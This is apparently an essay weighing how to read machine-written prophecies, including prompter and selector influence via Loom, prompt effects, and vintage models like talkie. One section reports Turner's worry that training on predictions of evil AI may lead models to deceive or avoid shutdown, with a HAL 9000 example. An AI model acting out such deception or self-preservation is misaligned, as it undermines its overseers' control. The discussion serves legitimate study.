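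On this reading, the strange images in the collage are the model's descriptions of itself. Mu, which searches the multiverse for solutions, stands for a program that weighs many possible texts. A puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy stands for something that speaks in any voice and has none of its own. The commentary takes even "don't worry everyone becomes me" fairly literally. It considers the idea, which Pressman finds frightening, that minds able to exchange their internal representations would have little reason to stay separate.

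Part of this can happen through ordinary conditioning. Machine-written text has telltale faults, such as loops and characters who forget what they said. Samples from earlier models, and discussion of them, were already on the internet before code-davinci-002 was trained. Suppose a model assigns a 1% probability to a program having written the page so far, and the page then shows five faults, each three times as likely if a program wrote it. The odds rise from 1 to 99 to 243 to 99, a probability of 71%. A page written by a program may well turn to the subject of programs that write. The output would then correctly describe the model's situation, but the calculation doesn't require the model to experience anything.

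janus got something like this from a base model in a machine-written chapter for *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan novel. Its characters begin to suspect that an incoherent AI is simulating them, and they are right. However, janus had steered the story into dreamlike confusion first and then let the characters notice it, so the prompter reading also has a claim on this example.

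Models' claims to recognise themselves in such texts carry less weight. Claude Opus 4, reviewing the commentary, wrote that phrases like "the static between your neurons firing" felt uncannily accurate. But Pressman had asked for its perspective "as an AI intelligence" and attached a long essay about machine self-awareness, so the review was likely to find something familiar.

### The forecast reading

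Taylor criticised Claude's prophecies one idea at a time, as one would criticise those of a human futurist such as Ray Kurzweil, the inventor known for predicting a merger of people and machines. Taylor thought it likely that AIs would form hive minds more readily than humans, and that some of the supposed resistance would lead people into hive minds. The basilisk seemed to Taylor to come far too late. Travel between galaxies is so slow compared with thought that any mind able to spread that far should have fixed its philosophical weak spots long before.

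Taylor claimed that the ideas are not good futurism by themselves, but that correcting them can lead to some. A tarot card could perhaps be used in the same way.

The simulator idea leads to a stronger claim, that a continuation dated 2031 could be informative about that year, provided the prompt calls for a careful forecaster. The process that produces a newspaper includes elections, wars and harvests as well as journalists, so a model that predicts newspapers well has learned something about how such events unfold. That knowledge still applies after the training cutoff, just as people who understand inflation can say something useful about next year's prices.

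But *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, an introduction to a collection of janus's essays, notes that a model generally lacks the information to identify the one true process behind a text. The model has to spread probability over several possible processes, which is why janus describes its continuations as branches of a multiverse. A single chronicle is one branch, and any forecast would have to come from many. If a treaty collapses in 30 of 100 chronicles, the model's probability of writing a chronicle in which it collapses is about 30%, give or take nine percentage points.

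That is still a probability about chronicles. Suppose the prompt gives a 90% weight to fiction, in which treaties collapse 60% of the time, and a 10% weight to sober forecasts, which give a collapse a 5% chance. The treaty will then collapse in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 54.5% of the chronicles, about eleven times the model's sober forecast. A larger sample would make the estimate of that share more precise, but would not bring it closer to the forecast.

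Another commenter on Taylor's post held roughly this view. They thought that knowledge of what can happen had informed Claude's story without fully constraining it, and that much of the story was wishful thinking in the shape of a typical narrative. The commenter who preferred the library reading added that most science fiction authors aren't trying to predict likely futures. The record outside fiction isn't encouraging either. A former housemate of janus recalls that they tried to predict share prices with a base version of GPT-4 and failed.

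### The cause reading

Whatever such texts show about the model that wrote them, they can end up on the internet and in the training data for new models. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who posts as TurnTrout (2025), described the danger in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. People publish predictions that powerful AI will have bad goals. Training a model on those predictions may strengthen its internal connection between being an AI and behaving badly. When someone later tells the model that it is an AI, it may act like the AIs in those predictions.

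The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes the last step before arguing against the worry. If the internet is full of text about evil superintelligences that kill everyone, killing everyone may look like the natural way to complete the prompt when a model becomes a superintelligence.

An older name for this kind of loop is hyperstition, a belief that helps make itself true. The word comes from the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group that Sadie Plant founded and the philosopher Nick Land later led. In *Hyperstition*, an interview with Carstens (2009), Land says that superstitions are merely false beliefs, whereas hyperstitions bring about their own reality by existing as ideas. His example is cyberspace, which began as fiction and attracted the investment that turned it into a technology. Economic confidence and the lack of it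 work in a similar way. Land also talks about ancient beings who plant ideas in the past from the future, but Turner's argument depends only on ordinary cause and effect.

Taylor pointed out that the material world limits what hyperstition can do. Believing in a bridge doesn't hold it up. Hyperstition can shape a language model's character much more easily, because developers make that character largely out of text.

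Land calls hyperstition a positive feedback circuit, and such circuits can be weak or strong. Suppose each incident of bad behaviour by one generation of models leads, through the news reports and stories it inspires, to r further incidents in the next generation. If r is 0.2, the loop eventually adds a quarter to the incidents that would have happened anyway, since 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. If r is 0.8, it multiplies them by five, and if r is 1 or more, the number keeps growing. Turner's argument gives a reason to think r is above zero but no estimate of its size.

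The replies to Turner contain the main objections. Raemon, a commenter, argued that a sufficiently capable AI would work out deception for itself, whatever its developers had removed from its training data. Turner answered that the danger is a disposition to deceive, which a model can lack even if it knows about deception. Raemon largely accepted this for near-term models but doubted that their deceptions would matter much. Another commenter discussed Turner's example of a model whose wish to avoid shutdown had been linked to a training passage about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This commenter thought the next most influential passage suggested that the model's understanding of self-preservation didn't depend on fictional computers.

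Daniel Kokotajlo agreed with Turner but worried that people would use the argument to silence those who warn about AI. Turner then added a notice that readers should intervene in AI training and leave human conversation alone. Turner thought self-censorship would hardly make a difference among trillions of words of other text. Turner also told Transformer, for *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the effect was still "pretty hypothetical". Testing it properly requires models trained on different writing about AI.

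Some people already write as though the effect were real. The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who writes partly for AI readers because he hopes to gain influence and teach them about subjects he cares about. Pressman's open letter in the collage, which advises future systems not to resent people who insult them, is also meant for AI readers. One reader thanked Pressman for adding it to the training data. The sceptic who disliked *language ex machina* was also thinking about later readers, and complained that its falsehoods were now "poisoning the web".

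### Where the readings agree and where they part

Several of these readings can be true at once. A person can pick an eerie passage from the outputs of a model that learned from science fiction, publish it, and so influence the next model. The cause reading is compatible with all the others because it concerns what happens to a text after it is written. The library reading is compatible with the modest form of the model reading, since a model's habits can come from the books it was trained on. The library reading conflicts with Pressman's form only if the model represents something about its situation that it could not have learned from human writing about machines.

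The prompter and model readings compete more directly, since the more of a theme the seed and the selector explain, the less of it can be attributed to the model. Selection also makes the forecast reading harder to defend, because someone who keeps the most beautiful or frightening futures is not choosing them by how probable they are.

| Question | What a yes would suggest | What a no would suggest |
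|---|---|---|
| Does the content survive a change of prompt? | The model drifts there by itself, perhaps because its training text does | The seed supplied it |
| Does it survive a change of selector, or having none? | The model or the seed is responsible | The selector's taste is responsible |
| Does it survive a change of training data? | It does not depend on the writing that was removed | The library supplied it; if the model's conduct also changes, the cause reading gains support |
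| Does it predict anything outside the text? | It contains usable information about the world | It is literature, whatever else it may be |

An experiment has to change only one of these at a time to be of much use. Taylor's rerun changed the model, the instruction and the selection method together, so nobody can tell from it which of them made the difference.

The last question is even harder to answer when the subject is AI. If a model writes a story in 2026 in which the AIs of 2028 deceive their makers, and they do, the story may have been a good forecast, or those AIs may have learned to deceive partly from being trained on it.

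## How much comes from the prompt and from the person selecting

The prompter reading depends on how far a person can steer a text just by choosing among continuations. janus built a program called Loom for this. The user supplies a prompt and sets the number and length of the continuations. A language model writes them, the user keeps one, and Loom requests a new batch that continues from it. Loom also stores the rejected continuations as branches of a tree, so the user can go back to any fork and choose differently. According to *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, the usual ways of accessing GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gave only one continuation at a time. socketteer's *loom*, the program's public code, also lets the user rewrite any branch and give the model a hidden "memory", which can differ between branches. The finished text doesn't show the user's choices, the rewriting or the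 memory.

Before Loom existed, janus used GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game, and pressed "retry" whenever a continuation disappointed. Then janus made a web app that showed up to a dozen continuations side by side. The stories improved so much that janus almost believed the company had brought in a stronger model, which it hadn't. Practice probably helped too. In one of these stories, a character described a "Loom of Time" for weaving possible worlds together, and a later branch produced an operating manual for it. janus was looking for such a tool at the time, and thought the manual could only have appeared because earlier choices had tuned the story to that problem.

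Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, tested a branching interface for GPT-3 with five users, who produced the equivalent of thousands of pages. The researchers found that a person could get coherent and interesting passages "through curation alone". Selection could even make up for GPT-3's limited input length, which excluded the early chapters of a long story. Some continuations happened to agree with those chapters, and the user could keep one of them. The long-range coherence of the Mu story in the collage may be partly due to this selection.

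Choices also matter more at some points in a text than at others. Reynolds and McDonell note that a model sometimes gives its top word a probability above 99%, and choosing a different word there produces only incoherent text. Where several words are about equally likely, each can lead to a different but sensible story.

### What a choice adds

Suppose a model would write a certain passage with probability p. If a person generates five continuations and keeps one, the chance that the passage is among the five is at most 5p. Selection can therefore make the passage at most five times as likely, however strong the person's preferences. That is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, where each bit is a doubling of the probability. A hundred such choices in a row add at most about 232 bits.

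The selector's 232 bits are few compared with the surprisal of a long text, which measures in bits how improbable the model finds it. A hundred passages of sixty words come to about 35,000 characters. At roughly one bit per character, their surprisal is about 35,000 bits, and the selector accounts for less than 1% of it. The rest came from the model's own sampling. At the same rate, 232 bits correspond to about forty words of English.

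But forty words are enough to say what a novel is about. Whether a text is eerie, for example, is a single yes-or-no question, so a theme accounts for very few of the text's bits. A theme that occurs in 20% of continuations appears at least once in 67% of sets of five (1 − 0.8⁵), and one that occurs in 5% appears in 23%. janus has described using sets that range from fewer than five continuations to more than a hundred. Even a theme that occurs in only 1% of continuations appears in 63% of sets of a hundred.

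Whatever the person keeps becomes part of the prompt for the next set of continuations. Suppose eerie passages make up 5% of a model's continuations until one enters the text, and 20% from then on. Without selection, the model will write about 17 eerie passages in a hundred. With the same model and opening prompt, a person who reads five continuations each time and keeps an eerie one whenever there is one will end up with about 65. A selector can contribute under 1% of the information in a text and still decide its subject, which is why janus could claim most of the ideas in *language ex machina* but almost none of the words.

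Choosing among five continuations adds at most 2.3 bits, and it adds nothing if they are all alike. This is more of a problem with post-trained models. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) compared how base models and their post-trained versions continued the same human stories, and found that post-training reduces the variation in theme, emotion and style. *textile*, a later tool of the same kind, connects to post-trained models such as Claude and Gemini, whose branches may offer a selector less variety than those of code-davinci-002 did.

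A reader may see only a small part of what a model wrote. janus's biggest tree was about 10,000 pages long and its longest branch about 300, so someone who read only that branch would see about 3% of the model's output.

### The argument over *language ex machina*

janus grew *language ex machina* from a one-line heading, but with a destination in mind. In the introduction, janus describes looking for a path to certain concepts that janus had never met in writing. They had to exist, janus reasoned, because they were coherent, and earlier explorations had already come near them. Some of them later went into *Simulators*.

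The reader who had objected to the fake Feynman quotation called the essay "no more meaningful than a Rorschach blot", an inkblot in which people see their own meanings. The critic cited a paragraph on how symbols come to stand for things, writing that its first sentence was acceptable but the rest was too vague. A human author can answer questions about a vague passage, but the critic suspected that any explanation of this one would also come from code-davinci-002.

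janus's defence was that the selection had been strict and deliberate, and had let through only passages that made some kind of sense. In the comments janus added that several people had called the essay one of the most profound things they had ever read, and that nonsense could not have this effect on several intelligent people. The critic replied by pointing to the history of crazy things that intelligent people have believed. Three years later the critic still held that pruning only works if there is something in the babble to find, and that here there had been nothing.

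The critic is right about the praise, because people can also find an inkblot profound. But the inkblot comparison goes too far, because someone picked these paragraphs one at a time to lead the reader to an idea, which nobody does with an inkblot. One could test whether readers get the idea by asking several of them separately what a passage claims and comparing their answers. The critic challenged a defender of the essay to do roughly this.

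The thread contains one small piece of evidence in the essay's favour. An admirer singled out its notion of "quantum poetics", in which settling on one word destroys everything else the sentence might have said. janus, the curator, called the same notion the most novel thing in the essay. It had suggested to janus that much of the physical world's complexity comes from random detail, added each time chance settles on one outcome. janus had already thought this about text from GPT models but not about physics. Another commenter disputed the physics, arguing that a fully deterministic universe could be just as complex. Even so, two readers took a similar idea from the same passage, and janus learned something from it, so the model had contributed more than a reflection of what janus already thought.

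janus's defence has an awkward consequence. The more strictly janus selected, the more reason there is to think that the essay means something, and the less it can tell anyone about what code-davinci-002 usually writes.

The essay includes an account, written by the model, of how the essay was produced. In it, an "(analyst)" picks out relevant passages, feeds them back into the program and heavily edits the result. The account is roughly right about the feeding back, but it contradicts janus's statement that the edits were small and occasional. Readers have to learn how such a text was produced from the person who made it.

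### What a change of prompt does

Prompts can have large effects even on simple tasks. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* mentions janus's finding that GPT-3 sorted a list of numbers better when the prompt looked like the output of a sorting program than when it asked for the list in order. Arram Sabeti described an early test with fiction in the 2020 post *GPT-3*. Sabeti invented a title, "They Come From The Earth", and an author, John Vickersonik, and changed only the line above them. One version of the line introduced an award-winning short story, another just a short story, and a third a story from fanfiction.net, a site for amateur writers. The fourth read "I wrote this short story plz enjoy". GPT-3 wrote five openings for each version.

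Sabeti had listed the four lines in order of expected quality, and reported that the results matched. The line mostly changed how the stories were written. In one of the "award-winning" openings, a crowd gathers to see a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". In one from the fan-fiction prompt, children dig up some wriggling black things, and scientists hurry over and identify them as cockroaches. The title affected what the stories were about. In more than half of the twenty openings, something comes out of the ground or invades, whichever line was used.

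This demonstration is convincing, but it is weak as a measurement. Sabeti judged the openings while knowing which prompt had produced each one. Someone sorting them blind might well misplace the fan-fiction opening about a hungry hunter with a can of beans that fell off a delivery truck, because it is livelier than most of the others. Five samples are also very few. A theme that occurs in 45% of a model's stories will be missing from all five about one time in twenty.

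Sabeti also published an op-ed by GPT-3, written as "an AI", on whether humans are intelligent. It calls the brain "the worst computer in the known universe". Sabeti found the op-ed surprisingly sarcastic, but the prompt was for an essay full of dry humour on why human brains may not really think. Sabeti had also picked the best responses. Readers who saw only the op-ed could easily have taken its scorn for GPT-3's opinion of humans.

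Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured the effect of prompts on a much larger scale, though not with fiction. They wrote ten prompts asking for uses for a plastic bottle and ran each one a hundred times on each of twelve models. The prompts included a plain request, one with an example, one that gave the model a creative persona, and one with typing errors. A scoring program rated the originality of the ideas. They then calculated how much of the variance, a measure of how widely the results spread, came from each source.

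| Source of the differences | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Choice of prompt | 36% | 4% |
| How a particular model responds to a particular prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Running the same prompt on the same model again | 11% | 34% |

The prompt affected originality nearly as much as the model did, but it hardly affected the number of ideas, which none of the prompts had tried to change. Haase and colleagues warn that people who run each prompt only once can mistake chance for an effect of the wording. If the effects follow bell curves, their figures imply that someone who runs two prompts once each on the same model will rank them wrongly about one time in seven for originality and nearly one time in three for the number of ideas.

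Chance probably matters more for a single story than the 11% suggests. Each originality score is an average over about 48 ideas in one response, which evens out much of the luck, and generating one story involves no such averaging. The prompt's 36% share also depends on which ten prompts the researchers chose. A more varied set would have increased it.

*CASPER in the Machine* (2026) sorted the characters in machine-written and human stories into categories and compared them by genre. When a prompt named the genre, the machine-written stories often had a similar mix of characters to human stories of that genre. One word in a prompt can therefore influence the whole cast, as one would expect if the word shifts the model towards a kind of document in its training data.

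Sample text in a prompt can contribute even more to the output. Pressman, under the name JD-P (2024), published a prompt for generating passages in Pressman's own voice. It includes ten of Pressman's posts as models of the style and asks for five paragraphs that begin partway through, as though taken from a longer work. The user fills in a theme and a first word for each passage, and changing these is an easy way to stop a model from writing nearly the same passage every time.

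The ten posts supply ideas as well as style. They discuss nanotechnology, Roko's basilisk, and whether the rationalist movement around Yudkowsky is a religion. One compares text to a hologram of the mind and describes an endless hall of cat faces as a local echo in "Mu's grand unfolding". If a passage generated from this prompt mentions Mu, the prompt is enough to explain it. The same applies to the collage, which opens with a series of human quotations.

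### What a fair report of such writing includes

Readers can judge a machine-written prophecy only if they know how somebody got it. Six facts cover most of what they need.

| What to state | *language ex machina* | Sabeti's story test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | code-davinci-002 | GPT-3, version not stated |
| Settings | Not stated | Temperature, nucleus sampling and a penalty on repetition |
| Full prompt | Yes | Yes |
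| Number of samples | Not stated | 24, of which 20 appear |
| Rule of selection | Passages that made sense and revealed something | The first five stories for each prompt |
| Edits | Small and occasional, but unmarked | A few long sentences cut short, some line breaks removed |

The four outputs that Sabeti left out were not stories; one kind was a copyright notice. Leaving them out is a form of selection, but a harmless one, because Sabeti mentions it and the rule doesn't depend on taste. A rule like janus's is harder to state exactly, and nobody else could apply it and get the same essay. This makes it more important to know the number of samples, because a reader who knows whether janus kept one continuation in five or one in a hundred can at least work out how much the selection could have affected the essay.

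The full prompt has to include everything the model received, such as hidden notes, sample texts and standing instructions. For Taylor's rerun, that would mean the collage's entries up to 2022 as well as the one-line request. Pressman's file gives the whole prompt but not the model or settings, so others can reuse the prompt but can't repeat what Pressman did with it. Even with every setting known, they may not get the same words. Haase and colleagues point out that a model's output can vary even at a temperature of zero, because of how the hardware divides up the calculations. A repeat should therefore compare how often a theme occurs over many samples.

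Edits can add more information than their length suggests. If someone types a name that the model gave a probability of one in 100,000, the name adds 16.6 bits, about as much as choosing among five continuations seven times. Marking typed words in a different colour would be enough to show where the edits are.

*Narrative Flattening* comes close to full disclosure. It cuts 3,500 human stories at four points each and takes five continuations at each cut, for a total of 70,000 per version of each model. It archives all the continuations used in the analysis, quotes the instruction "You are a fiction writer", and reports the continuations' actual lengths. A person working alone on one essay can't be expected to do all that, but Loom saves the rejected branches, so a curator could publish the whole tree with the finished essay.

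## Models that have read nothing after 1930

If what a model writes about the future comes from its training text, a model trained on different text should write about the future differently. In his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans proposed building "vintage" models, whose training text stops at a chosen date, such as 2019, 1900 or even 200 AD. If no later text gets into its training data, a model with a 1930 cutoff can't borrow from *Neuromancer* or from blog posts about AI takeover.

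Evans mainly wanted to use such models to check predictions. A developer who trains a model on text up to 2019 can ask it about the next five years and check its answers immediately. Investors call this backtesting. Evans thought the first year of the pandemic would be an especially good test, because human forecasters often got it wrong. Evans also suggested using vintage models to measure originality. If a model trained on text up to just before special relativity gives the theory's text a very low probability, the theory was probably very different from what people had already written.

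The main obstacles are finding enough old text and keeping it free of later knowledge. Evans estimated that a model might need 50 trillion words. Some later knowledge always remains, since even a perfectly dated archive has what Evans calls "a shadow of the future" on it, because what people store depends on what they care about.

### talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented talkie, the largest vintage model they knew of. It has 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Its training text is 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The total is about half a percent of Evans's 50 trillion words. The cutoff is the end of 1930 because works published by then are out of copyright in the United States.

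Much of the text also contains transcription errors, because nobody published digitally in 1930 and software had to transcribe scanned pages. In talkie's copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Emerald City is the "Emerald Cit4". In controlled tests, a model trained on ordinary scanned text did 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer scanning software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts into old pages, which is worse for a model meant to have read nothing after 1930.

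For comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The twin does better on standard tests, but removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap. The project's code page, talkie-lm, notes that the two bodies of text differ in subject matter as well as period. A difference between the models could therefore come from the number of patents in their training data as well as from when the text was written.

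talkie exists as a base model and as a chat version. To make the chat version, Levine and colleagues trained the base model on questions and answers taken from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged its replies, and further training favoured the ones that Claude preferred. A last round used selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this brings in modern habits, and report that a smaller, earlier talkie came out of the training writing in listicles.

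Talkie's developers hoped to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026, and thought they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text for later models. In October, the historian Benjamin Breen was still experimenting with the 13-billion-parameter chat version in *Who does Talkie say it is?*

### What vintage models write about the future

The best-known predictions, reported in The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, come from the chat version. Asked about 2026, it described a Europe of a billion people, with iron railroads everywhere and steamships that take ten days between London and New York. Ten days would have been a good time in the 1850s, but by 1930 the fastest liners crossed the Atlantic in under five.

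In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, Breen asked talkie "what year is it?" in 100 separate runs, and the median answer was around 1860. In another exchange, talkie's answers gave James Buchanan as the president and Abraham Lincoln as his likely successor. A forecast for 2026 from this model may therefore reflect the view from the mid-1800s rather than from 1930. Breen also asked 70 times about talkie's age, profession and home. The people described in the answers were overwhelmingly male and surprisingly often from London, and they included physicians, journalists and gentlemen.

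Breen believes the base model learned about the 1920s perfectly well, and that the manuals made the chat version more late Victorian. This is plausible, since one of the manuals dates from 1859. But Breen gives no matching count for the base model, and much of talkie's other training text is Victorian too.

In the one answer on war that The Decoder reports, talkie predicted that a second world war would not come, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". The same answer warned that China and Japan, or Italy and Yugoslavia, might clash, and that a spark might fall at any moment. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that another user got predictions of a world war in 1936, flying machines in everyday use, and a sun that stops shining by 1999. Neither outlet counted how often each answer came up. Someone could make talkie look prescient by quoting only the 1936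 war and the clash between China and Japan, or foolish by quoting only the rest.

Futurism suggests that the dead sun may reflect fears about the new millennium. I think the Bible is a more likely source, since the sun goes dark there at the end of the world, and Victorians printed and discussed it constantly. Breen saw something similar when a question about the distant future got an answer about Heaven and "the end of all things terrestrial". Breen would expect a person today to think of science fiction or climate disaster instead.

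Another user asked what the future held for computers. The model predicted a steady office job, from ten to six, with enough pay to live comfortably. In 1930 a computer was usually a person who did calculations. When asked about digital computers, the model explained that these were people who calculate on their fingers. This is a sensible answer to the question as a reader in 1930 would have understood it, so it is not evidence of whether the model could foresee electronic computing.

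In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found a similar mix of periods in their own vintage model, TypewriterLM. They asked a chat version to define nine words whose meanings the Industrial Revolution had changed. It defined "matches" as the act of matching and "coach" as a vehicle drawn by two horses, but "wheel" as a disk turned by a locomotive. The same model can give older senses for some words and newer senses for others, just as talkie can date itself to Buchanan's presidency or to Hoover's.

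Ranke-4B is a family of smaller models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models trained on Polish from before 1918, reports that they have 4 billion parameters and were trained on 80 billion tokens. An online discussion, *On what data is it trained?*, quotes the project's claim that when the 1913 version is asked about the gravest dangers to peace, its answer is Balkan tensions or Austro-German ambitions. The Balkan states had already fought two wars in 1912 and 1913, and the project attributes the answer to the newspapers, so it is not necessarily foresight of 1914. One participant asked how a model trained on everything up to 1913, possibly including Homer, could represent the viewpoint of 1913 in particular. Breen's hundred runs suggest that this is a serious problem.

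A vintage model's detailed account can be wrong, even when it describes the past. Gizmodo's *Talkie Is a ‘Vintage LLM’ Trained on Pre-1930 Data* reports that talkie described an 1882 cricket match that never took place. When the reporter asked about the famous match that did take place, talkie gave the wrong scores and invented at least one player.

### The surprisal study

Levine and colleagues also tried a measurement that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of questions. They computed talkie's surprisal for nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and averaged the results by decade. Surprisal rose after the cutoff, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

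The unit is bits per byte. For example, "The strike has ended" is 20 bytes long, because each letter or space takes one byte. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 1/4, "strike" 1/512, "has" 1/8 and "ended" 1/16, each given the words before it. The total is 2 + 9 + 3 + 4 = 18 bits, or 18/20 = 0.9 bits per byte. Dividing by bytes makes it fair to compare long descriptions with short ones, and models that cut text into different tokens.

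Luo and colleagues repeated the exercise on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries, with several vintage models.

| Model | Training cutoff | Bits per byte, events before cutoff | Bits per byte, events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 |
| talkie, chat | 1930 | 1.320 | 1.870 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 |
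| GPT-1900, base | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 |

Surprisal rises near each model's own cutoff. It stays nearly flat across the decades for Llama 3.1, a modern model, so the rise is not just a result of later descriptions being harder sentences. For an 80-byte description, the surprisal of talkie's base model is about 91 bits before the cutoff and 128 after it, which makes the later description more than 100 billion times less probable. The chat version's surprisal is higher throughout, which is another reason to treat the two versions separately.

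It would be natural to conclude that talkie could not foresee the later twentieth century. But three things are mixed together in the rise.

Memory is one reason surprisal may be lower for events before the cutoff. talkie may have read about an event of 1912, so low surprisal there is not evidence of foresight. In a separate test by Luo and colleagues, the chat version gave the right year and some other correct information for 34.5% of 719 events before its cutoff. It should have no memory of later events.

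Unfamiliar vocabulary also raises surprisal. One description of 1947 is "India and Pakistan become independent". A well-informed reader in 1930 could have expected British rule in India to end, but not the name Pakistan, which dates from 1933. A model that has never seen the name has to assemble it from unlikely pieces, which raises the surprisal whether or not the event was foreseeable. If a typical later description contains three such words, and each adds 12 bits more than a familiar word would, they account for 36 of the 37 extra bits. Luo and colleagues also scored the year along with the description. If "1965" adds 8 bits more than "1925", the date alone accounts for over a fifth of the rise.

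These figures are illustrative, but Luo and colleagues have evidence that wording affects models' scores. They took a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending to an everyday scene, kept scenes that need no modern knowledge, and had Claude rewrite some in the prose of around 1800. The modern model Qwen3-4B's score fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. talkie's score hardly changed, from 51.2% to 52.3%, so old-fashioned prose in general may affect it less than new names do.

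Neither study separates foresight from the effects of memory and vocabulary. A better test would pair each real event with a false one described in the same words. For example, it could compare the probabilities a model assigns to "Nixon defeats Humphrey" and "Humphrey defeats Nixon", since the unfamiliar names would lower both by about the same amount. The levelling off also fits the vocabulary explanation fairly well. Events seventy years ahead should be harder to foresee than events thirty years ahead, but a name that nobody had coined by 1930 is equally new in either case.

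### Knowledge from after the cutoff

Temporal leakage occurs when the training text contains information from after the cutoff. This can happen because a library catalogue gives the wrong date or a 1960 edition of an old book includes a new preface. Levine and colleagues trained a filter to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. An earlier, smaller version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

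The model's denial of a second world war is therefore rather odd, since it had some information about that war. Leaked facts may be too rare to affect most answers, or the question may lead the model to draw on the many articles from the 1920s that expressed hope for peace. Either way, a single answer doesn't reliably show what information a model contains.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks of later information into TypewriterLM to their sources. Their filter used one date for each publication, which for a series could be the year it began. A series on American mineral resources started in 1882, so the filter let through a later volume that mentioned the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. The *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which started in 1789, was the source of an early version's information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

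The leakage seems small. Asked about 1,025 events after its cutoff, talkie's chat version gave some correct further information about 0.9%, or roughly nine, and never also got the year right. That is still enough to make anecdotes unreliable, because someone who asks a thousand questions and publishes only the few impressive hits will be publishing the leaks. Leakage may also have distorted the surprisal curve. If talkie's training data included a little text about the 1940s, events from that decade will have lower surprisal than they should, which could partly explain why the rise is clearest in the 1950s and 1960s.

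### Asking a modern model to write as if it were 1914

Prompting an existing model would be cheaper than training one from scratch, if it worked as well. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave it passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, stated the date, and asked for a continuation in the same style. A second program, trained to date prose, then estimated when each continuation was written.

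GPT-4o's continuations looked as if they came from the twenty-first century. Underwood and colleagues compared the spread of the continuations' estimated dates with that of the real books, on a scale where zero means a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with twenty, so more examples didn't help. GPT-1914, a small model they trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006, though its writing was less coherent than GPT-4o's.

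Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further, worked better than prompting. A small version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on about two thousand period passages, scored 0.002. Human experts were harder to fool. Underwood and colleagues showed them four answers to a question and asked which one came from a real period source. The experts chose the real answer 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and the small untuned model's 4%. If they couldn't tell the answers apart, they would have chosen each about 25% of the time.

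The questions covered subjects that people now understand differently. A real description of sunrise on the moon from 1913 is full of colour, because nobody had yet seen a photograph of a world without air. To write such a description, a modern model has to leave out what it knows, but in up to 20% of answers the models mentioned it, with remarks such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that". *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found the same difficulty in forecasting when it told modern models to use only what people knew before a given date.

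Newer models have narrowed the gap. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses 866 questions built from texts of 1831 to 1930. When asked for something from 1884, GPT-6 usually produces prose that the dating program places within four years of the target. It still exaggerates period features, with "thees and thous" in the dialogue and women who are too pious. On tasks that require writing a passage, the best model scored 71.7, compared with 90 for real period answers. talkie's chat version scored 32.9, and its prose read as about thirteen years too modern for the requested dates.

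A modern model is now the better choice for producing a page that could pass for one written in 1884. But it is useless for testing the library reading, because its idea of what a Victorian would say about the future comes partly from later writing about the Victorians.

### What a different library changes

*Chronologic* also contains the fairest comparison so far. Underwood and colleagues gave open models several answers to each question, one real and the others wrong or out of period, and checked which answer each model assigned the highest probability. On questions with a missing phrase or sentence, talkie's base model picked the real answer 39.5% of the time and its modern twin 18.2%. On tasks that call for a whole passage, the figures were 24.9% and 13.6%. The two models have the same design and no one hand-picked their outputs, so the difference in scores comes from the text they were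 trained on.

This supports the library reading's main premise, with the reservation about subject matter. The predictions support it too. talkie's futures contain steamships, office clerks and the Last Judgement, and none of the answers described here contains an artificial mind. The dangers to peace that Ranke-4B named came from the newspapers of 1913. But the predictions are mostly single answers from chat versions, and a few manuals and a modern judge also influenced talkie's.

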